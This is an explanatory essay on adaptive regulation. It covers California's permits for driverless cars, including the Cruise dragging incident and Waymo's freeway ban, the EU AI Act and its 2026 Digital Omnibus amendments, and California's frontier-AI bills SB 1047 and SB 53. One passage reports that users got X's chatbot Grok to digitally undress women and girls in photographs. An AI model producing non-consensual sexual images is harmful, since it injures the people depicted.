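A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a permit for each step, whereas social media companies could launch products without asking anyone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, collects data on the cars, and widens or narrows what each company may do. This permit system is probably the most complete working example of adaptive rules for AI.

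### The permit stages

California's legislature told the DMV in 2012 to write rules for self-driving cars. The first rules, in 2014, covered testing with a driver at the wheel. In 2018 the DMV added permits for driverless testing and for public use, and in April 2026 it replaced all of these rules (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The table gives the main requirements for ordinary cars, from the DMV's two *Order to Adopt* documents, one for testing and one for deployment.

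| Permit | What it allows | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver supervises; no fares | Trials in controlled conditions, $5 million of insurance or equivalent, a safety case |
| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel; no fares | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a link to remote staff, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | Use by the public | 50,000 more test miles, a year's record of crashes, hard braking and stalled cars, a new safety case |

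The California DMV first proposed to require a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough. After companies commented, it required only a description of the case and its evidence, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. The commission's pilot permits allow free rides, and its deployment permits allow fares. Companies report to it every quarter on their trips, including service to wheelchair users and poorer areas. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the 2026 rules did not change these requirements.

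A DMV deployment permit covers only the areas, road types, speeds, hours and weather conditions that the company listed. To add freeways or a new city, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the company has to apply again with an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

These distances are too short to prove that a car is safe. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car twice as dangerous as a human driver would have about a two-in-three chance of completing a 50,000-mile test without an injury crash. The test stages screen out very bad systems, but most of the evidence must come from deployment. This process resembles provisional drug approval, except that every mile of use adds to the evidence and the DMV controls how far use spreads.

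Some companies avoided the permits by leaving the state. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a $150 testing permit, so the DMV cancelled its cars' registrations and Uber sent them to Arizona, which placed almost no conditions on testing. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. California also allowed testing with one safety driver, so requiring a permit might not have prevented her death.

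### What companies have to report

Until 2026, companies testing in California reported every "disengagement", meaning each time the self-driving system was switched off, even as a precaution. Journalists ranked companies by these figures, which made companies with cautious test drivers look as if they had bad software. The DMV dropped the reports because they weren't useful for judging safety. Companies now report failures of the driving system, and those with deployed cars also file quarterly figures on miles driven and cars that became immobilized in traffic.

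Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

In June 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or driver assistance that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and, for example, somebody died or went to hospital (Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*). The 30-second rule stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the software handed over control just before impact.

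NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 version added a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The 2025 version gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and excused self-driving companies from reporting minor ones with less than $1,000 of damage. The agency's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). NHTSA has since proposed extending the reporting, which the advocacy group Consumer Reports supports.

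Because California's rules depend on this order, the DMV requires companies to keep reporting to the state under the June 2025 version if NHTSA repeals the order. But if NHTSA only weakens it, California's requirement weakens too.

### Cruise

In August 2023 the utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned Waymo, and General Motors owned most of Cruise. The city's fire chief had objected that driverless cars kept getting in firefighters' way. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

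On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they did not mention the dragging. The DMV heard about it from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired found that staff had tried to show it all, but had internet problems and hoped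 the video would "speak for itself".

Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports under the federal order. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. It stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It blamed the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason.

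The DMV took 22 days to stop Cruise's cars, and about half of that delay was because it did not have the full video. Monitoring based on companies' own reports works only if companies are worse off hiding something than admitting it, and after what happened to Cruise, they had good reason to think they would be. The 2026 rules also let the DMV demand camera footage and sensor data after a crash.

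The California DMV asked Cruise to shrink its fleet in August 2023, but the DMV's rules gave it no clear power to order a reduction. Its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) therefore proposed "incremental enforcement measures" for cases that do not warrant full suspension. Under the final rules, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, bar it from a type of road, or make it put a driver back in the car. The DMV can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

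### Waymo and the freeway bar

Waymo kept expanding after Cruise stopped. It began charging for driverless rides in Los Angeles in 2024 and started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the DMV imposed restrictions. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that in June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not reliably recognise closed ramps and work zones on freeways. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo suspended its freeway rides and later resumed them.

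In November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and says the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

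The California DMV's freeway ban covers both deployment and driverless testing, but Waymo says it will continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). It can use those tests to collect the evidence it needs. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars kept running on city streets.

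Two more recalls followed within days, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). They cover all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one of the two still had no fix on November 30. The DMV may suspend any car with an open recall of its driving software, so it could stop Waymo's entire Californian fleet, but it has so far chosen the narrower restriction.

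Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November incidents. The DMV therefore acted on near misses, which would not have triggered a rule based only on crash statistics. But this was the second restriction in six months for the same fault, so the summer's fix had not been tested hard enough. The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, but the rules do not define what would satisfy it. The DMV could, for instance, require the cars to pass a set number of staged lane closures. It also judges case by case what counts as an "imminent hazard".

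### How much safer the cars are

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) reports this as 841 fewer crashes but advises caution about the method. The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

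Waymo's researchers build the human baseline in four steps:

1. They take police records of crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, keeping only ordinary passenger vehicles and similar types of road.
2. They divide the number of vehicles in those crashes by official estimates of miles driven, which gives a crash rate.
3. They adjust the rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
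4. They raise it to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Federal researchers put these at about 32 percent of injury crashes.

Waymo's crash count comes from its reports under the federal order and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The fourth step is reasonable because Waymo has to report crashes that a human driver might not report, but it makes Waymo look better. Without it, the human total would fall to about 700 and Waymo's advantage to about 73 percent, but the conclusion would still hold.

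An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller difference. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Austin was an exception, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

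The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo has carried passengers on freeways only since November 2025, so most of the 271 million miles probably come from other roads. The 82 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about freeways, where the DMV intervened.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than $r$ per mile:

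$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $n$ is about 275 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June. Any death raises the requirement, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Showing that the cars are clearly safer than average, rather than only as safe, would take billions of miles. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a finding by Waymo that is encouraging but rests on far fewer events than the injury figure.

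### Consent and delay

Critics of the permits object that people on the street are taking part in an experiment they never agreed to. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, the woman Cruise's car dragged had not chosen to take part. San Francisco could not refuse on its residents' behalf either, because the state issues the permits. City officials can comment on the rules, but in a comment published by SFMTA, the city's transport agency, they complained that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and dropped a requirement for a signal that firefighters could read from outside the car. The final rules require one only inside the cabin.

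Supporters reply that nobody consents to sharing the road with drunk or teenage drivers, and that Waymo's cars now impose less risk than the drivers they replace. This argument is persuasive for Waymo in 2026, but it could not have justified the first driverless tests, because nobody yet knew the risk. The better defence of those tests is that they were small, came after testing with a driver, and were backed by insurance that could compensate a victim. Elected legislators had also authorised them, which is a weaker form of consent than a patient gives in a drug trial but the usual one for risks on public roads.

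The opposite criticism is that granting permits slowly leads to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers would save many more lives over the following decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. By Waymo's figures, every million miles its cars drive in place of human drivers prevents about three injury crashes. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but could not charge for them in San Francisco until 2023.

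Part of that gap was technical, since San Francisco's streets are harder to drive. Permits have also not been the main limit on the benefits so far, because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year and a fleet of 4,488 cars could not replace much of that under any rules. The DMV also could not have known in advance which company would prove safe. In the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo held similar permits, and a faster process would have put more of both companies' cars on the road. The argument against delay is now strongest for Waymo's city driving, where the evidence is good, and weakest for new conditions such as freeways.

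### Why the method suits cars

An unsafe driverless car can injure or kill people, but the harm from each crash is local, so a small trial limits the total. Injury crashes are common enough that a few million miles allow a useful comparison with human drivers, a baseline that regulators rarely have for a new technology. When something goes wrong, the DMV can withdraw a permit and the cars stop, because each company controls its own fleet. The DMV can also remove one type of road from a permit and let the rest of the service continue.

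The main exception is a failure that affects every car at once. All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a bad update or a cyberattack could reach thousands of them before anyone recorded a crash. In a mild example, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights across San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025 and blocked streets until the company suspended service.

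## The European Union's AI Act: a law revised before it fully applied

The European Union's AI Act covers nearly all uses of AI, whereas California's permits regulate only one. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the next three years. EU legislators amended it in July 2026, before most of those duties had begun.

### Four sets of duties

The Act imposes different duties according to how much harm an AI system could do:

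- It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and, with some exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work.
- High-risk systems must meet a set of requirements before sale. Some are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, which Annex I of the Act covers. Others are uses in eight areas that Annex III lists, including hiring, education, policing and border control.
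- Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content.
- Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is

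$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, just under the threshold. The European Commission can also add a model that falls below it, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose such risks.

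The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to look for risks and reduce them, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and make sure that a person can overrule the software. It will then sign a declaration that the software complies and register the software in an EU database. No official has to approve the software before it goes on sale. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

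### How far the Act is precautionary

The high-risk rules give companies duties before anyone has shown that their products do harm. In this they resemble the strong form of the precautionary principle, but a company mostly judges its own compliance, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator.

In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) argue that EU digital law has moved away from its precautionary roots. Precaution deals with gaps in scientific knowledge about a hazard, whereas the AI Act and the EU's privacy and online platform laws deal with a technology's effects on fundamental rights and democracy. They say this change happened because harms such as misinformation are hard to measure and a few private companies hold most of the information and power. They still see elements of precaution in the AI Act's bans and computing threshold.

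The threshold is the better example of the two. It imposes duties because of what a model might be able to do, and computing power is only a rough guide to that. Most of the bans, by contrast, rest on a judgement that a practice is wrong. A government that scored its citizens would violate their rights even if the effects were fully known, so further research would not be a reason to lift that ban.

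The contrast with science is less sharp for high-risk systems. Researchers can measure whether hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. They cannot determine how large a difference is acceptable by measurement alone, but the same is true of the acceptable level of pesticide residues in food.

### How ChatGPT changed the draft

The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A system for diagnosing patients would be high-risk, and one for recommending films would not. This worked as long as each system had one main purpose.

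OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The same model could discuss a patient's symptoms, write a poem or produce software, so it had no single purpose that its developer could name. National governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems in 2021, but ChatGPT made the problem urgent. The European Parliament proposed duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, partly to protect their own AI companies. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, including the computing threshold.

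The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel treats this episode as proof that legislators cannot write "future-proof" rules. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he argues that AI develops abilities nobody can predict from earlier versions, so a law should include ways to amend it. The episode supports this argument, because even a generous reading of "intended purpose" would not have covered a model without one. Legislators were also lucky that the Act was still a draft, because if they had adopted it in early 2022, they would have needed a new law to add the chapter.

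### What can change without a new law

The Act has more provisions for its own revision than most laws. The table combines the timetable in its review clause (European Commission, *Article 112*) with the rules on who can make each change.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Parliament and national governments | Every year |
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | The Commission | Every year |
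| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and national governments | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Transparency duties | Parliament and national governments | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Computing threshold | The Commission | None of its own |
| Definition of an AI system, and the rest of the Act | Mostly Parliament and national governments | By August 2029, then every four years |

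The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Parliament and national governments have three months to block a change and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

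The final Act's definition of an AI system is harder to change than the one in the 2021 draft. The draft relied on a list of techniques in an annex, which the Commission could have updated. The final Act has a broad definition in its main text, covering systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Legislators hoped that a broad definition would not need updating. Schrepel criticises this approach.

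Two other parts of the system can change more easily. One is the detailed guidance for general-purpose models, which is in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Experts can revise the code without amending the Act. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way.

The Act also requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where developers can test systems before sale under a plan agreed with a national authority. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may set up a sandbox for systems that companies build on their own models. This matches Kaivanto's view that sandboxes suit applications better than models.

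Schrepel examined eight EU digital laws and says they contain "sensors without reflexes". The AI Act requires the Commission to carry out reviews but to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the Commission alone decides when that is. Schrepel proposes that developers send regulators continuous, machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could then start a review whenever the data crossed a preset limit.

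The Commission can remove high-risk uses under Article 7(3) as well as add them, contrary to Schrepel's claim that it can only add them. The main criticism still holds, because the Act has monitoring, a timetable and a responsible body, but no trigger for changing the rules. The computing threshold determines which models face extra duties, not when those duties should become stricter or looser.

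### The first annual review

The European Commission published its first review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk AI uses on May 20, 2026. The review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), draws on meetings with national governments, 547 replies to a public consultation, and 3,791 incidents recorded by the OECD between January 2024 and May 2025.

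Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other laws, such as copyright. The Commission looked more closely at about 30 percent of them. It found one clear gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act's existing ban on some manipulative AI did not apply because these systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

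The Commission chose to keep monitoring several other problems, including AI companions and chatbots that offer emotional support. Most such chatbots match no use on the high-risk list. If they also fall outside the list's eight areas, the Commission cannot add them itself, and it does not have to review the areas until 2028.

The review made a real attempt to gather evidence, but it had two serious weaknesses. The OECD collects its incidents mainly from news reports, which tend to miss harms that victims don't know about, such as when software unfairly rejects a job applicant. The review also came too early to test the Act. National authorities could not enforce the bans until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not begun. Most participating governments said they therefore saw no need to change either list yet.

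### The Digital Omnibus

By then, legislators had agreed on larger changes. The Commission had proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says a dispute over products that already have their own safety laws had delayed it. The changes took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls them the first formal amendments to the Act.

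The table compares the original timetable, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Responsibilities of the European Commission* (2024) summarises, with the new one.

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | August 2026 | Unchanged, but existing generative systems had until December 2026 to mark their output |
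| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies postponing the high-risk duties on the grounds that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to work out what that means for companies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret the requirements itself and risk a fine if a regulator disagreed.

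The Commission originally proposed a trigger. The duties for Annex III uses would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027:

$$t_{\text{start}} = \min(t_{\text{ready}} + 6\text{ months},\ \text{December 2, 2027}).$$

If the standards had been ready in January 2027, the duties would have started that July. Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, and the Commission cannot put off a decision about whether the standards are ready. But the duties will now start in December 2027 even if everything is ready a year earlier. They will also start then if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

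Competitiveness was another motive. In July 2025, more than 40 European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause, and the Omnibus also reduces paperwork for small and medium-sized companies. According to The Regulatory Review, some commentators suspected that the EU was also responding to pressure from the Trump administration to loosen rules on large American AI companies. Civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, Access Now and Witness, warned that giving in to this pressure could undo protections they had worked hard to win.

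The final text gives only limited support to the theory about American pressure. The Omnibus barely changed the duties for general-purpose models, which affect companies such as OpenAI and Google most directly. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems that these companies build on their own models. But the companies do benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules if they sell AI for uses such as hiring, and the text doesn't show what was said in private.

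### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

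A company may not sell a system designed to make such images. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces them. The developer is not responsible under this rule if somebody has to make significant technical changes to the generator before it can produce them. Users break the law only if they make such images on purpose.

The annual review had identified this gap, but it probably wasn't the reason legislators closed it. The Commission's consultation ended in July 2025, yet its November proposal contained no such ban. Around the New Year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and girls in photographs, which caused an international outcry. Parliament and national governments then added the ban during the negotiations, and they agreed on it about two weeks before the Commission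 published its review. Legislators had good evidence that the harm was widespread, but they acted on it only after the scandal.

### Learning or retreat

In a February 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation, defend the principle of revising the Act. They argue that changing a rule as understanding improves is "a crucial feature" of regulation and nothing to be embarrassed about. They compare AI to early steam trains. Officials then worried that passengers would suffocate at 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. They also reject waiting until the risks are clear, because technology and society keep changing in the meantime.

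Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser set politics aside and do not judge whether this particular revision was wise. Their standard is that regulators should take in new evidence and experience, and the main changes in the Omnibus meet it to different degrees:

| Change | Reason offered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudification apps | Rapid spread of a serious abuse | Recorded incidents, consultation replies and the Grok scandal |
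| Delay to high-risk duties | Late standards and authorities | Clear evidence that they were late, but none that the risks were smaller than expected |
| Weaker duty to train staff about AI | Burden on companies, especially small ones | Companies' experience and unspecified data |
| Separate AI rules for machinery | Overlap with machinery safety law | Legal analysis, not data on accidents |

The ban on nudification apps is the clearest case of learning, while the change to the AI training requirement for staff is closer to a retreat. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support this, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, is therefore wrong to say that nothing already in force was rolled back.

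The high-risk delay is harder to judge. Enforcing requirements that nobody had explained would have cost companies money without necessarily making anyone safer. But public bodies caused much of the problem. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and many governments were late in appointing their authorities. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, so next time they may wait to see whether the deadline moves.

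The delay also gives companies 16 more months to obtain an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of its hiring software before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but other systems have no deadline. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but it still gives companies some reason to avoid improving their products.

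Postponing the duties also delays what regulators can learn from enforcing them, but the Omnibus did not move the dates of the Act's reviews. The Commission must report in August 2028 on whether the eight areas need changing. The duties for those areas will have applied for only eight months by then, and the duties for AI in regulated products will start the day the report is due.

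## California's frontier AI laws and the argument over evidence

The EU's AI Act identifies the most powerful models partly by how much computation was used to train them. California's legislature used a similar test, with a threshold ten times higher, in two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and with disasters that had not happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Much of the argument was therefore over how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

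### The two bills compared

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million | Training took more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
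| Before training | Cybersecurity, a written safety plan and the ability to shut everything down | Nothing |
| Before release | Assess the risk; no release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a summary of risk assessments |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company writes and publishes its own, and must follow it |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | The company describes how it uses outside assessors |
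| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the computing threshold | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

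SB 1047 was closer to strong precaution, because developers would have had duties before they trained a model. But they would not have needed official approval for the model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

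SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer has to explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. Every three months or so, it has to send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from models it uses internally. The company can weaken its safety plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine amounts to no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model trained with $1 billion of computation could have been fined up to $100 million for a violation that caused harm.

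### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected to using a model's size and cost to measure its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would also have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for something risky. Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

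The worry about small models had some basis. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, Lindsey points to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training took an estimated 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold, but it scored higher on one benchmark than the leading models of a few months earlier.

Lindsey also criticises the requirement that a model exceed both the computing and cost thresholds. Analysts projected that the cost of training a model with $10^{26}$ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below the $100 million threshold in about 16 months, and the bill would no longer have covered new models of that size. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold.

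Newsom also wrote that "adaptability is critical", but the threshold was easier to change in the bill he vetoed than in SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 kept the threshold at $10^{26}$ and left changes to the legislature. An inaccurate threshold does less damage under SB 53, though, because a company covered unnecessarily has to publish documents but does not risk having to withhold a model.

### The expert report

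After the veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared that June. It endorses no particular bill and draws its main lessons from three histories:

- **Tobacco.** Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm. They publicly emphasised doubt anyway, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state ones.
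- **Energy.** Oil companies' scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the companies told the public that the forecasts were speculative.
- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected computers within a day, but by then the insecure design was hard to change.

In the first two cases, companies knew more than the public and had reasons to hide it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend starting with transparency, backed by outside assessors, whistleblower protection and incident reports. They cite an index in which leading AI developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks. They add that AI companies may not have the same motives as tobacco companies.

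The report also rejects the idea that policy must wait for observed harm. It counts models, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with history as evidence. It argues that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physicists understand nuclear explosions well, whereas the report calls the science of testing AI immature. But the report also gives evidence specific to AI. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, which is a reason to worry about biological weapons before anybody has used AI to make one.

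In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, drawing on the report's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

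The whistleblower provisions shrank too, and critics in Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that fewer people were eligible. An engineer who notices a danger but is not responsible for managing it has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report legal violations, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

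The report's motto was "trust but verify". SB 53 doesn't require audits, so it leaves much of the verifying to whistleblowers and to outsiders who read what companies publish.

### How much evidence a rule needs

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave them unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

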